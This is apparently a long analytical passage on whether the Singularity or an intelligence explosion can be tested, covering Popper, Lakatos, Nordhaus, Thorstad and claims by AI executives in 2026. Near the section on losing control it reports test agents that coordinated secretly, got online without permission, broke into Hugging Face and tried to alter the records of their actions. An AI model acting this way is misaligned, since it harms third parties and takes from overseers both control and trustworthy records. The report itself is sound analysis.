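Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied to Sumpter the next day. He was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion was likely, and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He pointed out that scientists cannot today directly test a forecast of the climate in 2100, but they can test the models of the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and water vapour from which it follows. He argued that the intelligence explosion could be a scientific hypothesis in the same way, although the evidence for it was far weaker.

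Häggström also read Sumpter as arguing that an intelligence explosion must be very unlikely because it is so much harder than, for example, building a robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind. Häggström's counterexample was the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had finished 16 times out of 16. Running 21 kilometres is much harder than running 500 metres, but he put his chance of completing the race at 0.97 and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995.

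Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely. He objected that he could build many plausible models of future AI, some with an explosion and some without, but had no data to choose between them. A model of Häggström's running, by contrast, is based on the results of thousands of runners. Sumpter suggested comparing the share of *On the Origin of Species* devoted to data with the share in an article on the intelligence explosion. They agreed to disagree, and Häggström guessed that they differed over how much deduction is acceptable in science for each observation.

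Sumpter had the stronger argument in 2013, when hardly anyone had tried to measure the returns to research on AI. Economists have since estimated these returns, r, and companies' records show how fast their software improves. But the estimates run from 0.4 to 3.6, and an explosion needs r to be above 1, so researchers can still use the same data to build one model with an explosion and another in which progress slows down.

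### Is the belief irrefutable?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2015) argues in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L* that belief in the Singularity is irrefutable, like all views based on faith. He also thinks that believers choose conveniently distant dates for it. He says that when they reply that a Singularity could happen, they show only that it is logically possible.

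Floridi also calls the belief "ludicrously implausible", which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is irrefutable. If evidence about today's computers can make the Singularity implausible, evidence about future ones could make it more plausible. Floridi's later essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* opens with the claim that true AI is "utterly implausible", and progress in AI can be evidence against that claim.

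Floridi's charge is fair against a believer who postpones the date each time it passes without becoming less confident. But the fault is the believer's, since someone else can hold the same idea in a form that evidence could refute. Floridi is equally critical of the people he calls "AItheists", who have faith that computers can never do certain things.

### Popper's swans

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, but "there is a black swan somewhere" is not, because however many white swans you count, there could still be a black one you haven't seen.

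"There will be a Singularity some day" fails for the same reason, because however many years pass without one, it could still happen later. Popper didn't think such claims were meaningless, though. People believed in atoms for more than two thousand years before anyone could test the idea.

The claim that there will never be a Singularity is falsifiable, and some sceptics conclude that they may assume it is true until someone builds a superintelligent machine. Häggström (2017) calls this misuse of Popper "vulgopopperianism", having encountered it at a seminar by two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. He saw no reason to presume either of two hypotheses true: that superintelligence is too hard for human technology to achieve by 2100, or that it is achievable by then if progress continues unhampered.

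According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi treated every argument for an early superintelligence as showing a "mere logical possibility". A believer could just as unfairly demand proof of an insurmountable obstacle and assume until then that superintelligence is coming. When Dubhashi compared the danger of superintelligence to that of a black hole from the particle collider at CERN, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments against the black hole, but nobody had published such arguments against the danger of superintelligence.

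The date makes both of his hypotheses testable, though slowly. But if there is no superintelligence by 2100, the word "unhampered" still lets believers defend the hypotheses by blaming a war or a regulation.

### Lakatos's unseen planets

Scientists rarely abandon a good theory after one bad result, and they are often right not to. By the 1840s Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

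The philosopher Imre Lakatos used cases of this kind to improve on Popper. In his account, a research programme has a hard core that its supporters won't give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions they can change, such as the number of planets. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of these prove correct. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures after they happen. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers expected revolution to come first in the most industrial countries and explained the failed prediction after it came in Russia.

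Both standards give different results for the four claims that make up most accounts of the Singularity.

The claim that technological progress accelerates is easy to test once someone specifies what to measure, as Kurzweil did with the computing power a dollar buys. His forecast for 2023 missed badly, but by Lakatos's standard his record is mixed. Before chip clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, Kurzweil predicted that when one way of building computers reached its limits, another would replace it. Graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations side by side, kept the growth going, but he had expected the replacement to be three-dimensional circuits built from molecules.

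One working machine would prove that superintelligence is possible, but only the discovery of a physical law that forbids it could refute the claim. In Lakatos's terms, the claim belongs to the hard core of a research programme, and supporters can't derive predictions from it until they add something about when or how superintelligence would arise.

The claim that self-improving machines will some day produce runaway growth can't be falsified, because it sets no deadline. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Later writers kept his argument and moved the date. Changing only the date is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because it protects the theory without predicting anything new. The growth equation is easier to test. It predicts shorter and shorter doubling times when r is above 1, and a few years of records from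 automated research could show that this isn't happening. Scepticism can also degenerate, as when someone who said that computers would never master chess, then Go, then conversation is equally sure about the next task, keeping the core belief and changing only the claims that protect it.

A promise of salvation or doom can't be tested until somebody says how to measure it. Kurzweil has come close to doing this. He expects that around 2030 medical progress will begin to add more than a year to diligent people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. National life tables could show whether this happens across a whole population, such as Japan's, but they don't record who was diligent.

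### What makes a prediction useful

A prediction can be falsifiable but uninformative. "Chips will be faster in 2030" might turn out false, but believers and sceptics both expect it to be true. A useful prediction specifies a quantity, a date and a probability. People with rival views must also disagree about it, and whoever judges the result should have nothing to gain from the outcome.

One possible test is to track the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of tests. Epoch AI found that this halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Someone who believes in a fast intelligence explosion might give a 50 per cent chance that it will fall at least eightfold during 2028, while someone who expects steady progress might give 5 per cent. If it falls that much, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a bystander who gave the explosion a 10 per cent chance should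 raise her estimate to about 53 per cent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.50 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and she should lower her estimate to about 5.5 per cent.

Neither forecaster is refuted in Popper's sense, because both allowed for either result. But a scorekeeper can give each of them a penalty, known as the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The believer's penalty is 0.25 either way. The other forecaster's penalty is 0.90 if the eightfold fall happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. One forecast proves little, but after fifty we can compare their total penalties to judge whose probabilities to trust.

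Few forecasts are worded as precisely as this one, so the choice of judge matters. Kurzweil and *AI 2027* both graded their own forecasts. A national statistics office is a better judge because it publishes its figures regardless of what anyone has predicted.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus devised tests that rely on figures of this kind. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), he asks whether cheap computing is about to make economic growth accelerate sharply.

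The answer depends on how easily computers can replace workers. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation from the paper. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) is 1.25. If *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of information capital, *X* is the effective amount of that capital and *L* is labour, then

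$$\frac{s}{1-s} \propto \left(\frac{X}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

With σ at 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so when *X* grows by 10 per cent a year, the left side grows by about 2 per cent. Information capital adds *s* times 10 percentage points to annual economic growth. It adds half a point when its share of income is 5 per cent, 5 points when its share is a half, and 9 points when its share is nine-tenths. Growth therefore accelerates as the share rises, even though the rate of innovation never changes. In this simplified version the share takes almost 150 years to climb from 5 per cent to a half, though it climbs faster if people save part of their rising income and buy more computers. If σ were below 1, the share would shrink and the extra growth would fade.

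Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as such a Singularity approaches, and looked for them mainly in official US statistics since the Second World War. One surprising sign is that wages should rise faster, because each worker has more and more capital to work with, even while labour's share of income falls.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Later US data |
|---|---|---|
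| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, and by 2.5–3% in 2024 |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year | Labour's share fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Outside computing, prices were falling only slowly | Memory chips became much dearer in late 2025 |
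| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Data centres are still a small part of the total stock |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century | Investment in it has surged |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Wages grew by roughly 1% a year after inflation in 2024 and 2025 |

*Failed Singularity Model* notes that four of the six signs pointed away from a Singularity. Only the shares of capital and of information capital were moving towards one, and at their recent pace neither would reach the required level this century. Nordhaus also argued that computing can come to dominate the economy only if people spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper. Spending had instead tended to move towards services such as health care, where productivity grows slowly.

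Newer figures look slightly better for the Singularity. Productivity growth of nearly 3 per cent is about what the United States had during the computer boom around 2000, and that faded. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. That would be a striking sign if it lasted, though companies imported much of the equipment. In the table, the rise in memory chip prices counts against the Singularity, but AI companies caused it by buying so many chips, so an AI boom can make this test fail.

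*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the tests and considers whether they help predict when advanced AI will arrive. They are not much help, because Nordhaus's trends come from decades in which computers could do only a small part of most people's jobs. If a machine that could do nearly all of those jobs arrived in 2035, σ would jump, but the statistics for 2015 would look much the same as if no such machine were coming. His results are good evidence that no slow economic Singularity was under way when he wrote, but they are almost no evidence either way about a sudden one that starts inside an AI laboratory.

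### The missing milestones

Modis tested the idea of accelerating progress more directly, by waiting to see whether predicted milestones arrived on time. His exponential curve put the next five milestones between 2009 and 2021, while his alternative S-curve put the next one in 2033. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five occurred, since nothing in those years compared with the Internet, the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy.

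Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone. It came ten years before the date predicted by his S-curve and fourteen years after the date predicted by the exponential. The S-curve was closer, and he had named AI in advance as a likely part of the 2033 milestone, which Lakatos would have counted in his favour. But an impartial judge would mark both dates wrong. Modis instead added AI to the data, fitted a new S-curve and kept his conclusion.

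He works hard to make the list less personal, emailing more than a hundred Nobel laureates and collecting 128 events from several sources. But few of the laureates contributed, and 25 of the events came from ChatGPT, which is itself part of the latest milestone. He argues that people usually recognise a great milestone at once, but in 1948 the *New York Times* announced the transistor in a few paragraphs at the end of its radio column.

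Someone could add the iPhone of 2007 to the list and say that the exponential missed its first date by only two years. But it is much harder to find five events as important as the Internet between 2009 and 2021, so the exponential's failure doesn't depend on Modis's judgment of which events matter. That failure is evidence against a steady acceleration of history as a whole, but it is little evidence about Good's feedback loop, which doesn't require one.

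### An 83 per cent chance of what?

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) try to replace opinions about the Singularity with a formal measure. They list nine abilities, including learning, creativity and initiative, and seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go. Each ability starts with a probability of 50 per cent. They judge how far each achievement demonstrates the ability, usually at 75 per cent or a little more, and use Bayes' rule to raise the probability. The average over the nine abilities is 83 per cent, which they give as the probability that an AI will surpass human intelligence.

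Bayes' rule is sound, but the numbers Lara and colleagues put into it are not measurements. When they rate an achievement such as a victory at chess at 75 per cent, they multiply the odds by 3. This assumes that the victory is three times as likely in a world where such an AI is coming as in one where it isn't. They themselves call the starting value subjective. Initiative stays at 50 per cent because they found no evidence about it. They enter only successes, so the result can never fall, and the average would still be 50 per cent if AI had achieved nothing.

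Averaging the probabilities is also wrong if such a machine needs all nine abilities. If the abilities are independent, their probabilities should be multiplied, and the product of the final figures is about 14 per cent. The choice between averaging and multiplying changes the result more than all seven achievements do. Because the 83 per cent estimate has no date, no future observation could show that it was too high.

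### Telling three futures apart

The most useful observations would distinguish a runaway process from steady exponential progress and from a slowdown.

A weak runaway would be hard to recognise at first. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in eight months and each later doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before, as it would with an r of 1.2 and the values of λ and β used earlier. The sixth doubling would begin after almost three years and take 5.6 months. That is still within Epoch AI's margin of error for the doubling time, 5 to 14 months, so even then an observer could not be sure that anything had changed. In a strong runaway, with each doubling a third shorter than the last, the second doubling would take 5.3 months and the fifth 1.6 months.

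A single speed-up, even one that passes Anthropic's twofold marker, could also come from extra chips, a better training method or a switch to tests that suit AI. The comparison is clearest when computing power and the tests stay the same. It becomes decisive only once AI does nearly all of the research, because until then r can be above 1 without any explosion.

| Observation | Runaway process | Steady exponential progress | Slowdown |
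|---|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double, with the same chips | Keeps getting shorter | Stays about the same | Keeps getting longer |
| Time for task horizons to double, on a fixed type of task | Falls repeatedly, with no new training method to explain it | Stays about the same | Rises, even as spending grows |
| Returns to research, r, once AI does nearly all the research | Above 1 | About 1 | Below 1 |
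| A company's progress after it automates its research | Speeds up, then speeds up again | Jumps to a new speed and stays there | Jumps, then fades |
| Economic growth | May lag for years, then rises sharply | Rises gradually, if at all | Stays at or below its present rate |
| What would count against it | Several doublings in a row that take no less time than the last, with research automated and enough chips | Several changes in the doubling time, all in the same direction | Many doublings on schedule without more researchers or chips |

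## Did the Singularity begin in 2026, as some AI executives say?

No AI company had fully automated its research by late 2026, so nobody could yet measure whether a runaway process had started. Some AI executives nevertheless announced that the Singularity was close or had already begun. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by it, which most didn't explain.

### What they said

The first three dates below come from Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The fourth statement comes from a lecture that Clark gave at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok and published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026).

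| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is standing "in the foothills of the singularity" | None reported |
| 22 July | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we are now, like, in the singularity" | None reported |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up |

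Hassabis did not say that the Singularity had begun. He spoke only of its foothills, and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "Singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he added that Musk had been making similar announcements for years. If Musk would have made the claim in any year, his making it in 2026 is little evidence that the Singularity began then.

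Altman had written about the subject at more length in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, which doesn't define the word either. He wrote that we were already past the event horizon and that AI was helping researchers to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He said this differs from an AI system rewriting its own code without people. He also described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve looks the same from every date, so someone in 1926 would have had as good a reason as Altman to say that they were in the Singularity.

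### Clark's evidence

Clark gave a definition and offered evidence, so his claim is easier to check. He told the IMF's audience that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the Singularity had begun, and he expected the pace of science as a whole to increase. For half a century, he said, countries had employed more and more researchers while each of them produced less. He thought AI could change that, and gave examples from four fields:

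- In software, Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.
- In mathematics, AI had proposed solutions to famous problems, including the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, and had often supplied the central idea.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible new drugs.
- In robotics, AI systems were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment by themselves.

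The mathematics is the most impressive of these. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. In July a mathematician's work with Anthropic's Fable 5 model led to a counterexample, which other mathematicians could check. The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, is less settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays its prize only if a solution is still generally accepted two years after publication.

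These examples show that AI can do things it couldn't do before, but they don't show that science as a whole has sped up. Showing that would take figures for whole fields, such as new medicines approved per thousand researchers, and a drug designed in 2026 still needs years of trials before it can be approved. Only the code example measures a rate, and Anthropic itself had warned in June that the amount of code exaggerates the gain.

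Even if science speeds up, that isn't runaway self-improvement. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $10 million in 2007 to about $1,500 by the end of 2015, which made much of biology faster, but the sequencing machines did not design their successors. Similarly, a model that finds a counterexample in algebra has not made the next model any better. Clark did, however, describe a feedback loop, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). AI would help people make discoveries, and these would improve the technology and infrastructure that support more capable AI. Such a loop can be powerful, but each cycle will take years because it depends on new infrastructure.

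The title of that article refers to an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Over four years that is

$$\left(\frac{44}{30.77}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 9.4\%$$

a year at most, since some of the increase may be inflation. China grew about that fast for three decades after 1980. The economy would double in just under eight years, whereas Hanson's next growth mode would double it in weeks or months. The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year if countries handle it well, as Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad* (2026) reports from the same meetings.

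### Good's machine and the explosion

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass every intellectual activity of every human, so one clear failure disqualifies a machine. GPT-6 doesn't qualify, because in OpenAI's tests it fails some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete. Marcus also lists ten things such a machine should be able to do, taken from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count AI could do no more than two. He is judging his own bet, but Good's definition is so demanding that the exact count doesn't matter.

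The best evidence on the other side is an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

An intelligence explosion could begin before any machine meets Good's definition, because it only requires machines that are capable enough at AI research. The fullest recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress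 into months or less. They conclude that the productivity gains from automated research "have not yet reached the threshold" for one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

Nineteen days before he announced that the Singularity was here, Clark therefore put his name to the statement that the threshold had not been reached. He had also said in May that AI would be able to design its own successors by 2028, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. In June, when pressed in a conversation published by Wisdom of Crowds, he gave the same year for recursive self-improvement. These statements are consistent only if he uses "the singularity" for a period that starts before the explosion. He writes of the "early stages" in the introduction to his printed lecture, which supports this reading.

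The computer scientist Stuart Russell found a similar gap in Altman's statements. He doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, because Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This shows that Altman was using the word loosely, though one of his two statements could still be right.

Chan and colleagues also estimate what full automation would bring. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That capacity would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if the models were as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues then project the effect using estimates of r, the returns to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of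 AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as now after about a year and a half.

That projection is fragile. Only one of the three fields has a 90 per cent range for r that lies entirely above 1. The projection also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That figure should be below 2, because researchers would duplicate some of each other's work.

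The conclusion that no explosion has started is also less firm than it sounds. It relies on the loose estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Chan and colleagues admit in a note that an intelligence explosion is hard to define exactly. But their definition is precise enough to exclude everything measured by November. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a year's progress took about six months. To meet the definition, two years' progress would have to happen in two months, which is twelve times as fast.

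Shorter gaps between releases are weaker evidence. Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and in 2026 it released a new frontier model about every 60 days. A company decides when to release a model and whether to call it new, so the gap could shrink without faster progress.

### An unpredictable future

Vinge's Singularity requires minds greater than our own and a future we can't foresee. The first condition has not been met if it means minds better than ours in general. The second is too vague to judge, because nobody has said how badly forecasts must fail.

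Some forecasts did fail in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, as Mowshowitz points out. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates five months earlier after METR's report. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the project now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. But experts also failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, which nobody calls a Singularity. Clark also discussed an economic model of 2030 in the lecture where he quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models.

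The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might not notice when the Singularity begins. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller can pass the point of no return without noticing any change. If he is right, the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 neither refutes nor supports the executives' claim, since life could seem ordinary whether or not the Singularity had begun.

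The comparison also shows why declaring a start date is odd. An event horizon's position depends on whether light will ever get out, which is a fact about the future. Similarly, "the Singularity has begun" is true only if the acceleration continues, so anyone who said it in July 2026 was making a forecast and should have given a probability. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models don't keep learning from their work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

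### Merging with machines, and losing control of them

The merger of humans with AI that Kurzweil predicts has not happened. Brain implants help a small number of paralysed people to move a cursor or speak, but no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Kurzweil expects the merger around 2045, so his prediction has not yet failed. People who consult a chatbot all day have not merged with it, any more than scholars merged with their libraries by relying on them.

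Another common definition is technological growth beyond human control. Of the people Business Insider asked about Altman's remark, only James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, supported the executives on this point. He said that AI had already "slipped from our control", and cited the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days.

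Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI launched the test, with the usual safeguards removed, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, notes that the agents never abandoned their assigned goal of getting a high score. Both points are correct, but they don't show that OpenAI was in control, because people can lose control of something they started.

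Still, OpenAI lost control of particular systems for a few days, but the definition is about the growth of the technology as a whole. That growth still depended on people in November, when METR found that human researchers were directing the work at Anthropic. Even Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who is very worried, wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, which implies that it hadn't lost control yet.

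Although the strong meaning is unmet, nobody controls the growth of AI in a weaker sense. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But this weaker sense describes most competitive industries. No single manufacturer could have stopped the growth of the car industry, for example, yet governments could still regulate it.

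### What the speakers stood to gain

Clark gave his lecture about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so he had a motive to impress investors. His warnings don't remove this suspicion, since the White House has accused Anthropic of scaremongering to win regulation that would strengthen its position against competitors.

A motive like this makes an announcement weaker evidence, but it does not make the announcement false. The same applies to sceptics' claims. Marcus stands to win a bet, and Huang sells chips to companies that might buy fewer of them if governments took the Singularity seriously.

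The same people's less promotional statements are more useful evidence. Clark signed the September paper in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), and Anthropic has said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". A founder who only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to sign a statement that the intelligence explosion hadn't started, so Clark's signature is better evidence of what he believes than his lecture is.

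The stock market can't settle the question either. Investors pushed Anthropic's shares 17 per cent above their offer price when trading began, but this is little evidence that they believe in the Singularity. Shares in newly listed American companies have risen by nearly a fifth on their first day, on average, since 1980.

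## What is it reasonable to believe while direct evidence is scarce?

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the indirect evidence is compatible with both a runaway process and a slowdown. Much of the published argument is about which side bears the burden of proof. Some people demand proof from believers, while others ask sceptics to name an obstacle.

### What Thorstad rejects

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the fullest case for putting the burden of proof on believers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the assumptions about growth.

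The hypothesis he rejects has three parts. The general intelligence of self-improving machines grows, the growth accelerates for a sustained period, and it ends in a break in history, after which machines at least several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people control our destiny.

Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 adds more at every step but always grows by 100 per cent, so exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. He says most defenders of the Singularity assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at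 18 months.

Not every argument Thorstad criticises requires growth that fast. Chalmers allows decades for each of his last two steps, so a thousandfold gain in twenty years might be fast enough for his argument.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. A claim with a prior of 1 per cent, for example, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. This arithmetic doesn't determine the prior, and Thorstad gives no number for it. He calls the claim extraordinary because the growth rates are so unusual, so a slower version should start with a higher prior. He has also become a little less confident. The working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". The published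 version calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low credence".

The second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so handing the work to machines won't remove it. He is right, but growth can still accelerate if r is above 1, because the supply of artificial researchers then grows faster than the difficulty. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar point in the comments on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, only a reason to ask for a strong argument.

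Third, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, just as the tasks left to people limit how much partial automation speeds up research. This is a serious objection to the idea that growth will approach infinity. It is a much less serious objection to a slower Singularity, because research that went ten times as fast would still do a decade's work in a year.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that physics sets limits. Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they would rule out superintelligence only if they were close to the human level, and he doesn't argue that they are.

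Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies the time it takes to produce each new generation of AI as another limit on growth. Suppose that each generation is twice as capable as the last, and that the first takes eight months, the next four and the next two, but that no generation can take less than one month. Growth then stops accelerating after fourteen months and never becomes infinite. But capability keeps doubling every month, a 4,096-fold increase in a year. Showing that growth can't be infinite therefore doesn't show that the change would be small.

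Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he thinks few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent.

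This argument depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten at any level, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, is one candidate, although nobody has shown that it measures intelligence in general.

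### The defences by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best arguments for the hypothesis overcome these doubts. He objects that Chalmers's only example for the proportionality thesis, Turing, is a single data point from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet designed no computers. Chalmers could refer only to design ability instead, but it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design ability to pass on. These objections leave the proportionality thesis unsupported, but they don't refute it.

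Bostrom's defence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is more detailed. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power *O*, by its recalcitrance *R*, the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. If a machine does its own research, *O* may rise in proportion to *I*, and growth is then exponential if *R* stays constant. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that *R* falls as 1/*I*.

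Thorstad goes through the five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that machine intelligence would be easy to improve. Three describe plausible improvements, such as training a machine on the whole Library of Congress, but nothing shows that they would be enough to reach superintelligence. The other two, a single brilliant software insight and a machine using its general reasoning to improve itself, mostly restate the singularity hypothesis.

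The assumption that *R* falls as 1/*I* rests on Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that computing capacity doubled about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence grew more slowly than computing capacity anyway.

The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. By 2014, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much effort as in 1971, but it also added about two million times as many transistors. Recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement, and the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence (*I*) is measured by the number of transistors, recalcitrance (*R*) fell roughly as 1/*I*<sup>0.8</sup>, and Bostrom's equation still gives hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other reply, that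 intelligence improves far more slowly than hardware, which in turn depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### A weaker singularity

In *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad and other critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with machine learning data and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

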